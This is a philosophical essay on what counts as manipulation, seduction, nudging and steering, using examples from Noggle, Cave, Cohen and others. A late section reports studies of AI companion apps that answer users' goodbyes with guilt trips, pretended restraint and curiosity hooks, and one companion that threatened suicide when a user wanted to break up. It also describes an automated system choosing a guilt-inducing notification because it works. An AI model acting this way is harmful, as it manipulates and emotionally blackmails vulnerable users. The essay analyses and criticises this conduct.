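Treating manipulation as a kind of pressure makes it much easier to say what Mark is doing. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, gives an early account of this sort. They describe a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug and makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, but agrees for the sake of their relationship. The doctor hasn't persuaded the patient, but he hasn't coerced him either, because the patient could refuse, though it would be awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King class such "in-between" cases as manipulation.

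This puts manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure, much as Feinberg's spectrum of force does. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the upper limit where the incentives become so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. They also say that the manipulator wants to get the target's agreement more than he wants to convince her in good faith that doing as he wishes makes sense from her own point of view.

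Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account well, because both make refusing more unpleasant. Iago doesn't fit it, since he attaches no penalty to Othello's trusting Desdemona. But most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure say only that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative. They allow that there may be other forms of manipulation.

Even this more modest claim is too strong. A library that charges 20p a day for overdue books puts pressure on borrowers to return them, and the pressure is far from coercive, but nobody thinks the library is manipulating them. Peter, the father who kept arguing for law school after his daughter Claire wanted him to stop, also put her under a good deal of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pressing unwelcome but rational arguments on someone doesn't seem to be manipulation, however excessive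 it is.

The fine is a fixed, public price for a particular inconvenience, whereas the doctor relies on the patient's anxiety about disappointing him, which has nothing to do with whether the drug is any good. This difference is in the kind of pressure, not the amount, so it can't be shown as a position on the scale.

### Where the verdicts split

The table applies three of the definitions to six of Irving's tactics. It omits the definition of manipulation as bypassing reason because a literal reading would exclude all six, while a loose one could include almost any of them.

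| Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm (1) | only if Tonya doesn't notice its effect on her | no | no |
| Exaggeration (2) | yes, if she takes it for honest advice | yes | no |
| Guilt trip (3) | no | yes, if the guilt is excessive | yes, if she gives in to escape the guilt |
| Nagging (7) | no | no | yes |
| Gaslighting (8) | yes | yes | no |
| Emotional blackmail (9) | no | only if she gives his feelings too much weight | yes |

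No tactic clearly counts as manipulation under all three definitions. Each definition gives opposite results for gaslighting and nagging, though English speakers readily call both manipulation.

Whether a guilt trip involves trickery or pressure depends on details that the name leaves out. If Tonya has treated Irving badly and he makes her feel as guilty as she should, he isn't tricking her. He may still be pressuring her, if she does what he wants mainly to make the feeling stop. If she has done nothing wrong, he is both tricking and pressuring her.

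Charm fits these definitions worst, since only the hidden-influence definition might include it. Klenk lists charm among the pressure tactics, but Irving's charm doesn't make Tonya worse off for refusing, unless he lets her see that it will end if she refuses. Leaving charm out may not be a mistake, since the people Muir and colleagues surveyed placed friendliness on the persuasion side of the scale.

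### Putting trickery and pressure together

The simplest response is to join the two definitions with "or". Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. He first proposed that one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by "playing on a supposed weakness". He then restricted pressure to cases where the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he thinks will keep the target from resisting. His final definition therefore requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

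The narrower version excludes the library, which charges everyone the same and isn't aiming at anybody's weakness. The doctor does play on a weakness if he knows that the patient hates to disappoint people. Rudinow's own case is less straightforward, because the weakness is a strange one. The malingerer who wanted a bed in a psychiatric ward beat the psychiatrist by exploiting a duty to admit people whom the police bring in.

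Philosophers disagree about whether the malingerer manipulated the psychiatrist. In 1996 Noggle was reluctant to call such cases manipulation and preferred "maneuvering", because the malingerer changed the psychiatrist's circumstances without interfering with her mind. He compared the difference between maneuvering and manipulation to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. By 2021 he was treating such cases as a distinct form of manipulation, which he calls situational. He also includes in this category attaching an unpopular amendment to a bill so that the bill's supporters vote it down.

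Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than using just one of them, but it doesn't say what, if anything, the two have in common. "Jade" turned out to be the name of two different minerals that look alike, and "manipulation" may likewise be the name of two different things. Most philosophers would accept this only after looking for a better explanation, because speakers who call both nagging and gaslighting manipulative don't seem to be using the word in two senses.

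#### Greenspan's hybrid

Greenspan writes that manipulation seems to "have a foot in both" coercion and deception. In one of her examples, a psychology class trains its professor, a behaviourist, to move out of his favourite corner by looking interested only when he stands elsewhere. The students' tactic resembles a threat, because he loses their attention if he stays put. It also involves concealment, because he doesn't know they are doing it on purpose. If he knew, he might not mind their looking bored.

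As a definition, this would require every case of manipulation to contain some of each, which is easy to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that peer pressure can occur without false beliefs, and misdirection without pressure.

But Greenspan says she is not spelling out the conditions of manipulation, and some of her examples involve no concealment. In one, everyone at certain faculty meetings is expected to announce a vote before the secret ballot, which makes it harder to dissent. She wants to explain what people object to in manipulation. She argues that the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice, and she compares this to price-fixing. This describes the professor's complaint well, if he has one, but it can't identify manipulation, because a racketeer also takes more than his share of power.

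#### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

Noggle has more recently tried to find what trickery and pressure have in common. He set out his account in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and developed it in a 2025 book. He defines manipulation as influence that works by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery leads her to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure leads her to act *akratically*, which means acting against her own judgement of what would be best, out of weakness of will. When Tonya gives in to nagging, she still thinks Y is the better choice but can't hold out any longer.

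If this is right, it explains why the library isn't manipulating anyone, since a borrower who returns a book to avoid a fine has made no mistake. It also explains why manipulative pressure feels different from an ordinary incentive, as the target may later be annoyed with herself for giving in.

The claim about weakness of will is the weak point. Noggle himself writes in the encyclopedia that it remains to be seen whether people will find it convincing, and he refers readers to Cohen's doubts. Suppose Tonya would pay £30 to do Y instead of X, and an evening of Irving's sulking is as bad for her as losing £50. Giving in leaves her the equivalent of £20 better off than holding out, so she can calmly decide to do X without any weakness of will. She would show weakness of will only if avoiding the sulking were worth less than £30 to her, say £10, and she gave in anyway.

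On this account, Irving seems to manipulate Tonya if his sulking is mild and she gives in out of weakness, but not if it is so unpleasant that giving in makes sense. It would be strange if he could stop manipulating her by sulking harder. We can't say the harsher sulking is coercion either, because Tonya can still acceptably refuse and put up with an evening of bad company.

Noggle has at least two replies. He could say that Tonya's £50 is itself a mistake, because Irving has got her to take his moods too seriously, as Hansel tried to do with Gretel. That will be true of some people, but others have learned from experience how unpleasant a friend can be. Or he could point out that manipulation is an *attempt* to induce a mistake, so Irving may be counting on Tonya's weakness even if she gives in for a good reason. This fits people who nag in the hope of wearing somebody down, but not a blackmailer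 like Mark, who would be happy for Carola to conclude that eating a bad lunch is rational.

Klenk thinks manipulation should be defined by what the influencer fails to care about, not by a mistake. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This definition covers both Mark and the gaslighter. It also covers a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because those arguments win votes, and it allows for manipulation that nobody intends. But it may cover too much. The library doesn't introduce fines to reveal the importance of punctuality, and a shop that cuts its prices wants more customers whether or not they reflect on anything. To exclude these cases, Klenk would have to say that a fine or a low price reveals a reason by creating one, but Mark's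 threat also creates a reason.

### Giving up the search for a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers conclude that manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" exhibits "combinatorial vagueness". She connects the word with several features, among them deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and interfering with deliberation. None of these features is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. The term "combinatorial vagueness" comes from the philosopher William Alston, as Jongepier and Klenk explain in *Online manipulation* (2022). He used it for words whose conditions of use we can list, although we can't sharply separate the combinations that are sufficient from those that are not.

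Cohen's 2025 book turns this into a fuller theory. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that its instances resemble clear cases by sharing enough of a list of features, none of which is required. In a chapter on respect, Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, describes the essence of manipulation as treating other people as if they were machines, which he calls "mechanification". An influence is manipulative to the extent that this metaphor suits it. The features that make it suitable include:

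- the intention to influence the target in this machine-like way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that the target doesn't want
- departing from what we would expect in the situation

Gaslighting has all of these, at least when the gaslighter is a friend. A teenager's nagging is transparent and predictable, though it exploits the parent's limited patience. On Cohen's account, gaslighting is therefore close to the centre of the concept and nagging is nearer the edge, with no line between them. Most people would probably agree with that ranking, though Muir and colleagues did not ask about gaslighting.

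If Ackerman and Cohen are right, much of the disagreement arises because each earlier definition requires a feature that is common in manipulation but not always present, so someone can always find a case that lacks it. In another chapter, Cohen (2025, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*) argues separately against defining manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion, because arguments and other kinds of influence are so mixed in real life that they are often two aspects of the same thing. For example, a doctor's tone of voice may be part of why a patient listens to a sound argument.

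Philosophers' definitions may also differ because they are reporting different concepts, each fairly precise. Jongepier and Klenk observe that philosophers test definitions against "our" intuitions without establishing whose those are, and that intuitions may vary by time, place and social background. Or the word may cover just two things, trickery and pressure, as "jade" covers two minerals. In that case, clear cases should fall into two groups with little in between, whereas a cluster should include plenty of mixed cases. Guilt trips and the conditioned professor do look like mixtures, but philosophers' examples can't settle this because their inventors chose them to challenge particular definitions.

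It is partly fair to complain that the cluster view gives up, because an unweighted list of features can accommodate almost any verdict. Cohen could say that nagging has enough of the features to count as manipulation or that it has too few. Jongepier and Klenk reply to worries of this kind with a comparison adapted from Sophie Grace Chappell. Geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. The comparison works for clear cases such as Iago, but it helps less when the disputed cases are the ones we most want to decide, such as that of a doctor who picks the more alarming of two equivalent statistics.

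Cohen calls the metaphor constitutive of the concept, and it is meant to explain why the features on the list belong together. But if every case of manipulation must fit the metaphor to some degree, then all cases share something, and the theory is closer to a definition than it first appears. The metaphor also fits some influences that nobody calls manipulation. An employer who pays by the item puts money in and gets work out, much as one does with a vending machine. Cohen could reply that piecework has few of the other features, since it is open, expected and mostly welcome. That reply would use the list to correct the metaphor, even though the metaphor was supposed to explain the list.

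The choice also has moral consequences. Jongepier and Klenk note that if manipulative acts share no element, there can't be a single moral reason against all of them. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and concludes that manipulation isn't always even *pro tanto* wrong. That premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Every case could still be wrong, some because they deceive and others because they apply unfair pressure, just as mushrooms can all be poisonous without containing the same toxin. Cohen therefore needs examples of manipulation with none of the features that could make it wrong. His best candidates are small kindnesses, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly, but those are also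 the cases that other philosophers are least willing to call manipulation.

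## Seduction and the arousal of desire

Seduction relies heavily on charm, which fits the main definitions of manipulation badly, so it isn't obvious that seduction is a kind of manipulation.

Eric Cave, in a draft of *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, describes a couple, Pat and Sam. Pat desires Sam but suspects Sam may be a bad choice in the long run, and resolves to abstain from sex with Sam for a month to get some perspective. Sam is unhappy about this, and one evening smiles a great deal, gazes into Pat's eyes and touches Pat at every opportunity. Pat pleads exhaustion and tries to go to bed, but Sam helps Pat undress, and Pat's arousal overwhelms the resolution.

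### Four criteria

Sam changed how strongly Pat wanted something without changing what Pat believed. Pat learned nothing that evening about whether the relationship was a good idea. Seducers often change beliefs too, and a commenter on the blog post *Seduction* (2007) suggests that flowers and serenades may simply show someone that you are romantic and value her happiness. If she responds only to that information, "persuasion" seems the better word. If the moonlight also strengthens her desire, it is seduction.

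Seduction can also be open. Pat presumably knew what Sam was doing, and it worked anyway. Some people want to be seduced, which would make little sense if seduction had to be secret.

Seduction often works against an earlier resolve, as it did with Pat, but it doesn't have to. Cave defines it broadly as turning someone's initial unwillingness to have sex into willingness based on sexual desire. This can include seducing a friend who had never thought of the seducer sexually and had not resolved anything.

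The fourth criterion is the target's participation. A racketeer needs the shopkeeper to pay but doesn't care whether she wants to, whereas Sam needed Pat to want sex and to act on the desire. This may be why people who have been seduced often blame themselves. The Underground Thomist, a blog, includes the blame in its definition of seduction as persuading someone to commit a moral wrong by manipulating her own motives, so that she shares the seducer's guilt. This definition covers talking an accountant into fraud, but it excludes Sam unless sex with Pat was wrong, and it has the usual drawback of a moralised definition.

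Whether Sam manipulated Pat depends on the definition of manipulation. Sam didn't hide the influence or attach a penalty to refusing. But Sam tried to make Pat's desire stronger than Pat's own judgement supported, which counts as manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account. Someone who wins over an uncommitted friend by being good company probably doesn't manipulate the friend. An act can be seduction, manipulation or both, because "seduction" describes what the influence arouses, while "manipulation" usually describes a fault in how the influence works.

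### Temptation, charm and enticement

Hughes (1999), in *Temptation and the Manipulation of Desire*, discusses Frank, a recovering alcoholic who hasn't had a drink for five months. At an office party for a friend who is retiring, a colleague who knows about Frank's condition tells him that one drink in the friend's honour won't hurt, and Frank is tempted. Hughes argues that temptation, in the main sense of the word, requires the person to think that what he desires is in some way wrong. A guest with no drinking problem might accept the same drink without being tempted.

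Temptation also differs from seduction in that a person can be tempted without giving in. "Smith tempted Jones to rob the bank, but Jones took a nap instead" makes sense, but "Smith lured Jones into the dark closet, but Jones took a nap instead" contradicts itself. "Seduce" works like "lure", since if Pat had gone to sleep, Sam would only have tried to seduce Pat. Temptation also doesn't need another person, since Frank could tempt himself by walking into a bar.

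A car salesman charms a customer if he is such pleasant company that she wants to please him, whatever she thinks of the car. He entices her if he offers free winter tyres, because she already has a use for them. He seduces her, in the broader sense of the word, if he takes her for a drive along the coast that leaves her longing for a convertible she had decided she couldn't afford.

LaChance Adams, in *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction*, describes seduction as trying to create in another person a desire for "greater proximity to oneself". This excludes the convertible salesman, who only wants the customer to be closer to a car, but includes a cult recruiter who makes a lonely student long to be with him and his friends. The recruiter might later keep the student short of sleep, cut him off from his family and threaten to exclude him. These methods may work better than warmth,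 but they wear down the student's resistance or put pressure on him, so "seduction" describes only the first part of the recruitment.

### Cave's argument about "unsavory" seduction

In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave argues that some kinds of seduction are always at least presumptively wrong, even when nobody uses force or fraud or exploits someone's desperate circumstances. He is responding to people who think sex raises no moral problem in such cases. His main example comes from Neil Strauss's *The Game*, a book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries, who teaches what he calls "Speed Seduction", asks an uninterested waitress questions that remind her of past feelings of attraction. He links those feelings to particular gestures, touches and objects, then uses these over dinner to attach the feelings to himself.

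Cave calls a seduction unsavory if it alters the target's motives in a way that bypasses her rationality. This creates a puzzle, because neither part is wrong alone. Ordinary arguments alter people's motives, and foreplay often bypasses rationality. Cave's explanation of why the combination is wrong goes roughly as follows:

1. People can reflect on their motives and add, drop or reorder them for reasons.
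2. We should not undermine this capacity in others.
3. Changing someone's motives by bypassing her rationality undermines it, because she cannot accept or reject the change for reasons.
4. Unsavory seduction changes motives in this way.
5. Unsavory seduction therefore always involves something wrong, even without force or fraud.

Cave treats the second premise as one moral constraint among several, so the conclusion does not make every such seduction wrong on balance. He also uses "bypass" narrowly. Jeffries bypasses the waitress's rationality because he gives her no belief that would, if true, be a reason to change her motives. If Jeffries had lied about being rich, he would have given her an apparent reason, and Cave would have to object to the lie on other grounds.

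An obvious objection is that upbringing and accident constantly change our motives without our having a say. Cave answers that deliberate changes differ from these, just as a planned drowning differs from an accidental one. The third premise seems more vulnerable. The waitress might notice her odd attraction the next day, laugh at it and understand herself better. Cave says that Jeffries would still have failed to respect her capacity to manage her motives. That is plausible, but it would mean that Jeffries wrongs her by disrespecting this capacity rather than by damaging it.

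The example also assumes that the technique works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers almost certainly exaggerate the power of hypnosis and conditioning. If the waitress warmed to Jeffries because he asked interesting questions and listened to the answers, she had reasons of a sort for warming to him, and he had only attempted an unsavory seduction.

The encyclopedia also reports a version of Cave's theory that distinguishes conscious "concerns" from unconscious "non-concern motives" and defines "motive manipulation" as influence that engages the second kind. Applied to seduction, this definition seems to cover much more than the draft's account does. People often fall for a voice or a way of laughing without knowing why, and a suitor who laughed that way on purpose would be engaging an unconscious motive. Barton (2017), in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*,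 argues against Cave that it may be valuable for us not to understand some triggers of attraction.

Cave admits that the case of Pat and Sam is a problem for the draft's account too. Sam strengthened a desire that Pat already had, so there was no new motive for Pat to accept or reject, yet most people would think that Sam bypassed Pat's reasoning. Cave concludes that different unsavory seductions may be wrong for different reasons. Barton proposes worrying less about rationality and more about willpower. This suits the case better, because Sam succeeded by wearing down Pat's ability to keep a resolution, not by interfering with Pat's reasons for making it.

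### Does love need manipulation?

Cave's other test case is ordinary courtship, which he calls morally innocuous in *Unsavory Seduction* (2009). The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that people still make their own choices when others manipulate or deceive them, and that romantic love depends on some manipulation and deception.

As Cave reports her argument, early love usually involves manipulation. When we love someone who may not love us back, we hide our faults and act much more interested in their eccentric uncle's talking parrot than we are. New love is also usually too fragile for complete frankness. Someone who simply argued that she was in love and deserved to be loved back would probably end up alone. So if manipulating people's feelings is wrong, almost every romance begins with someone doing wrong.

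Cave replies that nothing prevents people from being straightforward, and that this might even work for someone with enough justified confidence in her own merits. But his main reply is that putting on an act gives the other person apparent reasons for affection, so it doesn't bypass her rationality in his sense.

This exempts courtship from Cave's principle, but it also exempts a suitor who invents a career and a dead wife. A better answer may be that both people on a first date expect each other to show their best side. That expectation makes good behaviour and a clean shirt harmless, but it wouldn't excuse a suitor who was still feigning an interest when the other person had to decide whether to marry him.

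Buss seems right that the deceived partner still chooses. But a shopkeeper who pays a racketeer also chooses to pay, so the fact that the partner chose can't show that they have nothing to complain about.

### Conly on seduction and coercion

Sarah Conly's 2004 essay on seduction and rape treats common seduction as weakness of will that one person deliberately induces in another. The target agrees to something she would reject if she had a moment to think calmly. Anderson's *Sex under pressure* lists methods from Conly's discussion, including wheedling, whining, mild intimidation, petty deceits and threats to end the relationship.

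Conly uses Wertheimer's two-part test, mainly the part about wrongful threats, to separate this from coercion. A man who says he will leave unless sex becomes part of the relationship is making a threat and intends his partner to fear losing him. But Conly thinks he is within his rights, as a wife is when she threatens to divorce an unfaithful husband. She compares giving in to such pressure with giving in to a high-pressure salesman, who may behave badly but is not a robber. Employers, parents and teachers are different because they have no right to use their power in this way. She doesn't think criminal law should police the ordinary cases, although civil courts once heard lawsuits for seduction.

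Anderson accepts these conclusions about the law. However, much of what Conly describes isn't seduction by the criteria above. Whining rarely makes anyone want sex. A woman who agrees to sex to stop the whining has given in to pressure, as a parent does to a nagging teenager. She feels no desire, so this isn't seduction even on Cave's broad definition.

Anderson himself objects that Conly looks only at two individuals. The existence of men who use violence to get sex affects a woman whose date won't take no for an answer, whereas the existence of robbers doesn't make a wheedling relative any more effective. He cites studies suggesting that many women pressure reluctant men, in numbers comparable to those of men who pressure reluctant women. But men are more likely to use violence if refused, and women are less able to resist it safely, so the same words can put more pressure on a woman. Eurozine's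 *unjust sex vs rape* supports finer distinctions, as Conly does, but agrees with Anderson that her approach is flawed.

Cave, in *Boorish Sexual Pressuring and Significant Moral Risk*, argues that even mild pressure between people who don't know each other well always imposes a morally problematic risk on its target. The same doesn't seem true of charm or flirtation, which is another reason to keep Conly's list separate from seduction.

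### Seduction that goes both ways

LaChance Adams asks whether seduction could be consensual, mutual and even ethical. Her definition allows for this, since two people can each try to make the other want to be closer, whereas they could hardly overcome each other's will at once. Simone de Beauvoir, on whom she draws, held in *The Second Sex* that genuine love requires two people to recognise each other as free. On this reading, a seducer can invite desire without treating the other person as a conquest, and must be open to the other's influence in return. In *Vulnerability is the gateway to pleasure*, LaChance Adams adds that intimacy grows through respect, curiosity and a willingness to reveal oneself. Jeffries lacks at least the last of these, because he works on the waitress's feelings without revealing his own.

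In *Ethical Seduction*, Tillman also thinks that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself. It can be good when it indirectly engages desires people already have, either by strengthening positive emotions they are out of touch with or by removing "problematic inhibitions" that make them resist what they freely desire. This explains why someone might later be glad that a shy admirer persisted. But Sam could easily describe Pat's month of abstinence as a problematic inhibition. Sam would be wrong, because Pat adopted it for a sensible reason, but a seducer is badly placed to judge this fairly.

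### When a companion app won't say goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps respond when users try to leave. The researchers had a language model play the user and, after four exchanges, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them.

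Five of the apps used what the researchers call emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of their replies. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used it. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but only the replies came from real use of the apps. Actual users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in the three sets the researchers checked, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

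In a later experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five messages from the apps, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table gives the word that seems to fit each tactic best.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the reply | Seconds spent after the reply | Closest word |
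|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" and a kind wish | – | 0.23 | 16 | none |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | seduction or temptation |
| Restraint | grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | pretended force |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | manipulation |
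| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | mild manipulation |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | manipulation |
| Ignoring the farewell | not tested | 3.2% | – | – | neither |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

According to the abstract, these messages increased engagement "by up to 14×". That must refer to the number of messages, since the time people stayed rose only about sixfold. Some of the increase is also just conversational, because an unfinished remark invites an answer in a way that "take care" doesn't. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite to the chatbot.

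The promise of one more thing comes closest to seduction. It openly arouses a desire to know something, just after the person has said they intend to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this message raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. One app's companion offered a selfie, which is a better example by LaChance Adams's definition because the offer is meant to make the user want more of the companion itself. Either message is also a trick if the app has nothing in particular to say or show.

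"I need you" is closer to a guilt trip. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed after any of the messages, though after 15 minutes with Jessie they may not have cared enough to feel guilty. Anger helped explain why people sent extra messages, and one participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The message about grabbing the user's arm imitates physical force, but it removes no options, because the user can still press a button on the screen to end the conversation.

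Ordinary readers seem to accept the researchers' word. When 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies, they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the researchers didn't ask whether the replies were seductive, so this doesn't show that people prefer "manipulative" to "seductive". The promise of one more thing held people longest, yet it made these readers no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it than the neutral goodbye did. They barely minded the tactic, as people often don't mind charm.

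Seduction usually takes longer than a single farewell, so it may be better to look for it over the course of a relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom shared parts of their chat histories. The companions escalated the emotional intensity of the relationship, asked users to look after them and coaxed them to keep talking. Some pushed unwanted sexual conversations, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) likewise describes chatbots that act as if they have an emotional stake, for instance by mentioning "the love that we shared".

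"Seduction" is a good word for creating intimacy so that the user wants more of it. The suicide threat is emotional blackmail, much like the terrible cook's threat to his wife. Chen and Hiniker prefer the term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", but a user can know that she is talking to a program and still find it hard to leave. A sample of sixteen volunteers, many of them from online forums, can't show how common this is.

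Both words normally imply that somebody is trying to influence the user. De Freitas and colleagues say the contrast with Flourish supports their assumption that an app's purpose shapes how it says goodbye. One app is weak evidence for this. A company that rewarded its chatbot for long conversations might also end up with guilt trips that nobody there had planned.

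## Steering toward an outcome, with or without intent

The word "steer" can describe a guilt trip that nobody planned because, unlike "persuade", "coerce" and "seduce", it doesn't imply anything about what the influencer had in mind. An influencer steers a target by adjusting what the target encounters so that a chosen outcome becomes more likely, provided the influencer would have adjusted it differently if the target had reacted differently. This last condition excludes accidents. For example, a cafeteria manager steers her customers if she puts fruit at eye level because they take what they see first, and would move it to the bottom shelf if they took more from there. A manager who puts fruit at eye level because only that shelf is refrigerated isn't steering her customers, even if they eat just as much fruit, because she would leave it there whatever they took.

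### A program that keeps whatever works

Suppose 100,000 users of a photo-sharing app haven't opened it for a week, and the company wants them back. A language model writes three notifications, which nobody at the company reads. A program sends each notification to 1,000 of these users, chosen at random, and counts how many open the app within an hour.

| Notification | Users who open the app |
|---|---|
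| "There are new photos from people you follow" | 40 of 1,000 |
| "Maya has posted for the first time in months" | 70 of 1,000 |
| "Your friends are starting to wonder where you are" | 110 of 1,000 |

The program then sends the third message to the other 97,000 users. If the rate stays the same, 10,670 of them will open the app, compared with 3,880 if it had sent the first. This meets both conditions for steering, because the company chose the outcome and the program would have sent the first message instead if more people had responded to it. The program needs only the three counts, without any information about guilt or loneliness, or about whether anyone's friends are really wondering.

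Similar methods can serve purposes that everyone welcomes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that choose the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Such a system must change what students believe to be useful. A teacher who tries another explanation when the class looks puzzled also meets both conditions, as does a racketeer who makes escalating threats until the shopkeepers pay. Steering therefore overlaps with the other four general words, and you can't decide whether to object just from knowing that somebody is steering you.

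### Nudges and unavoidable framing

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the word "nudge" for a mild kind of deliberate steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nudge as a subtle, non-coercive influence that somebody introduces into people's decisions to get them to choose better. The first cafeteria manager is nudging her customers if she wants them to eat more healthily. Defaults can also work as nudges. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms, where the default greatly affects how many people register because changing it takes effort. "Sludge" means making something harder than it needs to be in order to discourage people from doing it, as when a gym lets you join online in a minute but makes you cancel by letter.

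Even nudges that seem innocent because they only provide information may influence how people choose. Accurate nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to choose food for their health when they would otherwise have chosen it for its taste.

Wording can matter too, as it did when the doctor mentioned the 10% of patients who die and not the 90% who survive. Some evidence suggests that real patients respond the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would agree to an operation if their surgeon gave the survival rate, but only 45 if she gave the death rate. Then for at least 15 of them, whether they have the operation depends on which rate she gives.

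Some defenders of nudges argue that this can't be manipulation, because the surgeon has to give one figure first, even if she gives both, and the manager has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. When he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, the fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse him.

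The reply defeats the argument, because it shows that an influence can be unavoidable in general and still be wrong when somebody uses it on purpose. But it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones could have kept as still as the crowd allowed. The nearest equivalent for the surgeon would be to toss a coin to decide which figure to give first, so that she influenced her patients without steering them. But if she has good evidence that people overestimate the danger when they hear about deaths first, tossing a coin would leave half her patients with the more misleading impression. Jones's bump is wrong because of what it does to his rival. If he had been bound to fall against somebody and had chosen a large man over a small child, nobody would object to the choice.

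Philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. According to Klenk, Sunstein himself counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. That definition would probably cover a surgeon who gives only the survival figure, and perhaps a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. A surgeon who gives both the survival and death figures and explains that they describe the same risk still has to put one first, but patients can much more easily notice how the presentation affects them.

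### Steering through the situation

These nudges leave people's options unchanged and rely on how people react to those options. Other steering changes the situation. Rudinow's malingerer tricked the policeman, but he manoeuvred the psychiatrist without tricking her. He steered her, whether or not he also manipulated her, because he involved the police so that the hospital's rules would make her do what he wanted.

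The political scientist William Riker invented the word "heresthetic" for what he described as "structuring the world so you can win". He wrote about the "poison pill", an amendment that people add to a bill to defeat it. Suppose that 60 members of a 100-seat parliament support a bill and 40 oppose it. The opponents propose an amendment that 15 supporters like but 20 other supporters can't accept. The opponents dislike the bill with or without the amendment, but all 40 join those 15 in voting for the amendment, which passes by 55 to 45. In the final vote, the 20 unhappy supporters join the opponents, and the bill fails by 60 to 40.

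The 20 members' opponents steered them by choosing an amendment that would make them vote against the bill. The opponents didn't need to deceive the members or change their values. The members did find the amended bill unacceptable, and they may have known exactly why the amendment was there.

Gerrymandering, another tactic that the encyclopedia lists under Riker's heading, differs in that it steers an election without influencing the voters. Suppose that five of nine voters support Blue and four support Red, and a mapmaker divides them into three districts of three. She puts two Red voters and one Blue voter in each of two districts, and the remaining three Blue voters in the third. Red wins two of the three seats despite having fewer votes. The mapmaker has not changed what any voter believes, feels, wants or does, so this isn't influence in the sense used here. When people call gerrymandering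 manipulation, they may mean it in the older sense of manipulating election returns.

### Looking for someone who meant it

If a friend sent you the message about friends wondering where you are, just to get you to open an app, you might well call it a guilt trip. It is less clear whether the notification program manipulates anyone by sending it.

People can manipulate without a conscious plan, as Joan seems to do with her extravagant presents. Baron requires only an aim and recklessness about the means, and adds that the manipulator need not be aware of the aim. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while they consciously intend not to. These are good reasons not to require conscious intent, but they don't show that a program can manipulate. Joan plausibly wants her relatives to feel guilty, even if she doesn't admit it to herself, whereas the program has three numbers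 and a rule for choosing the highest.

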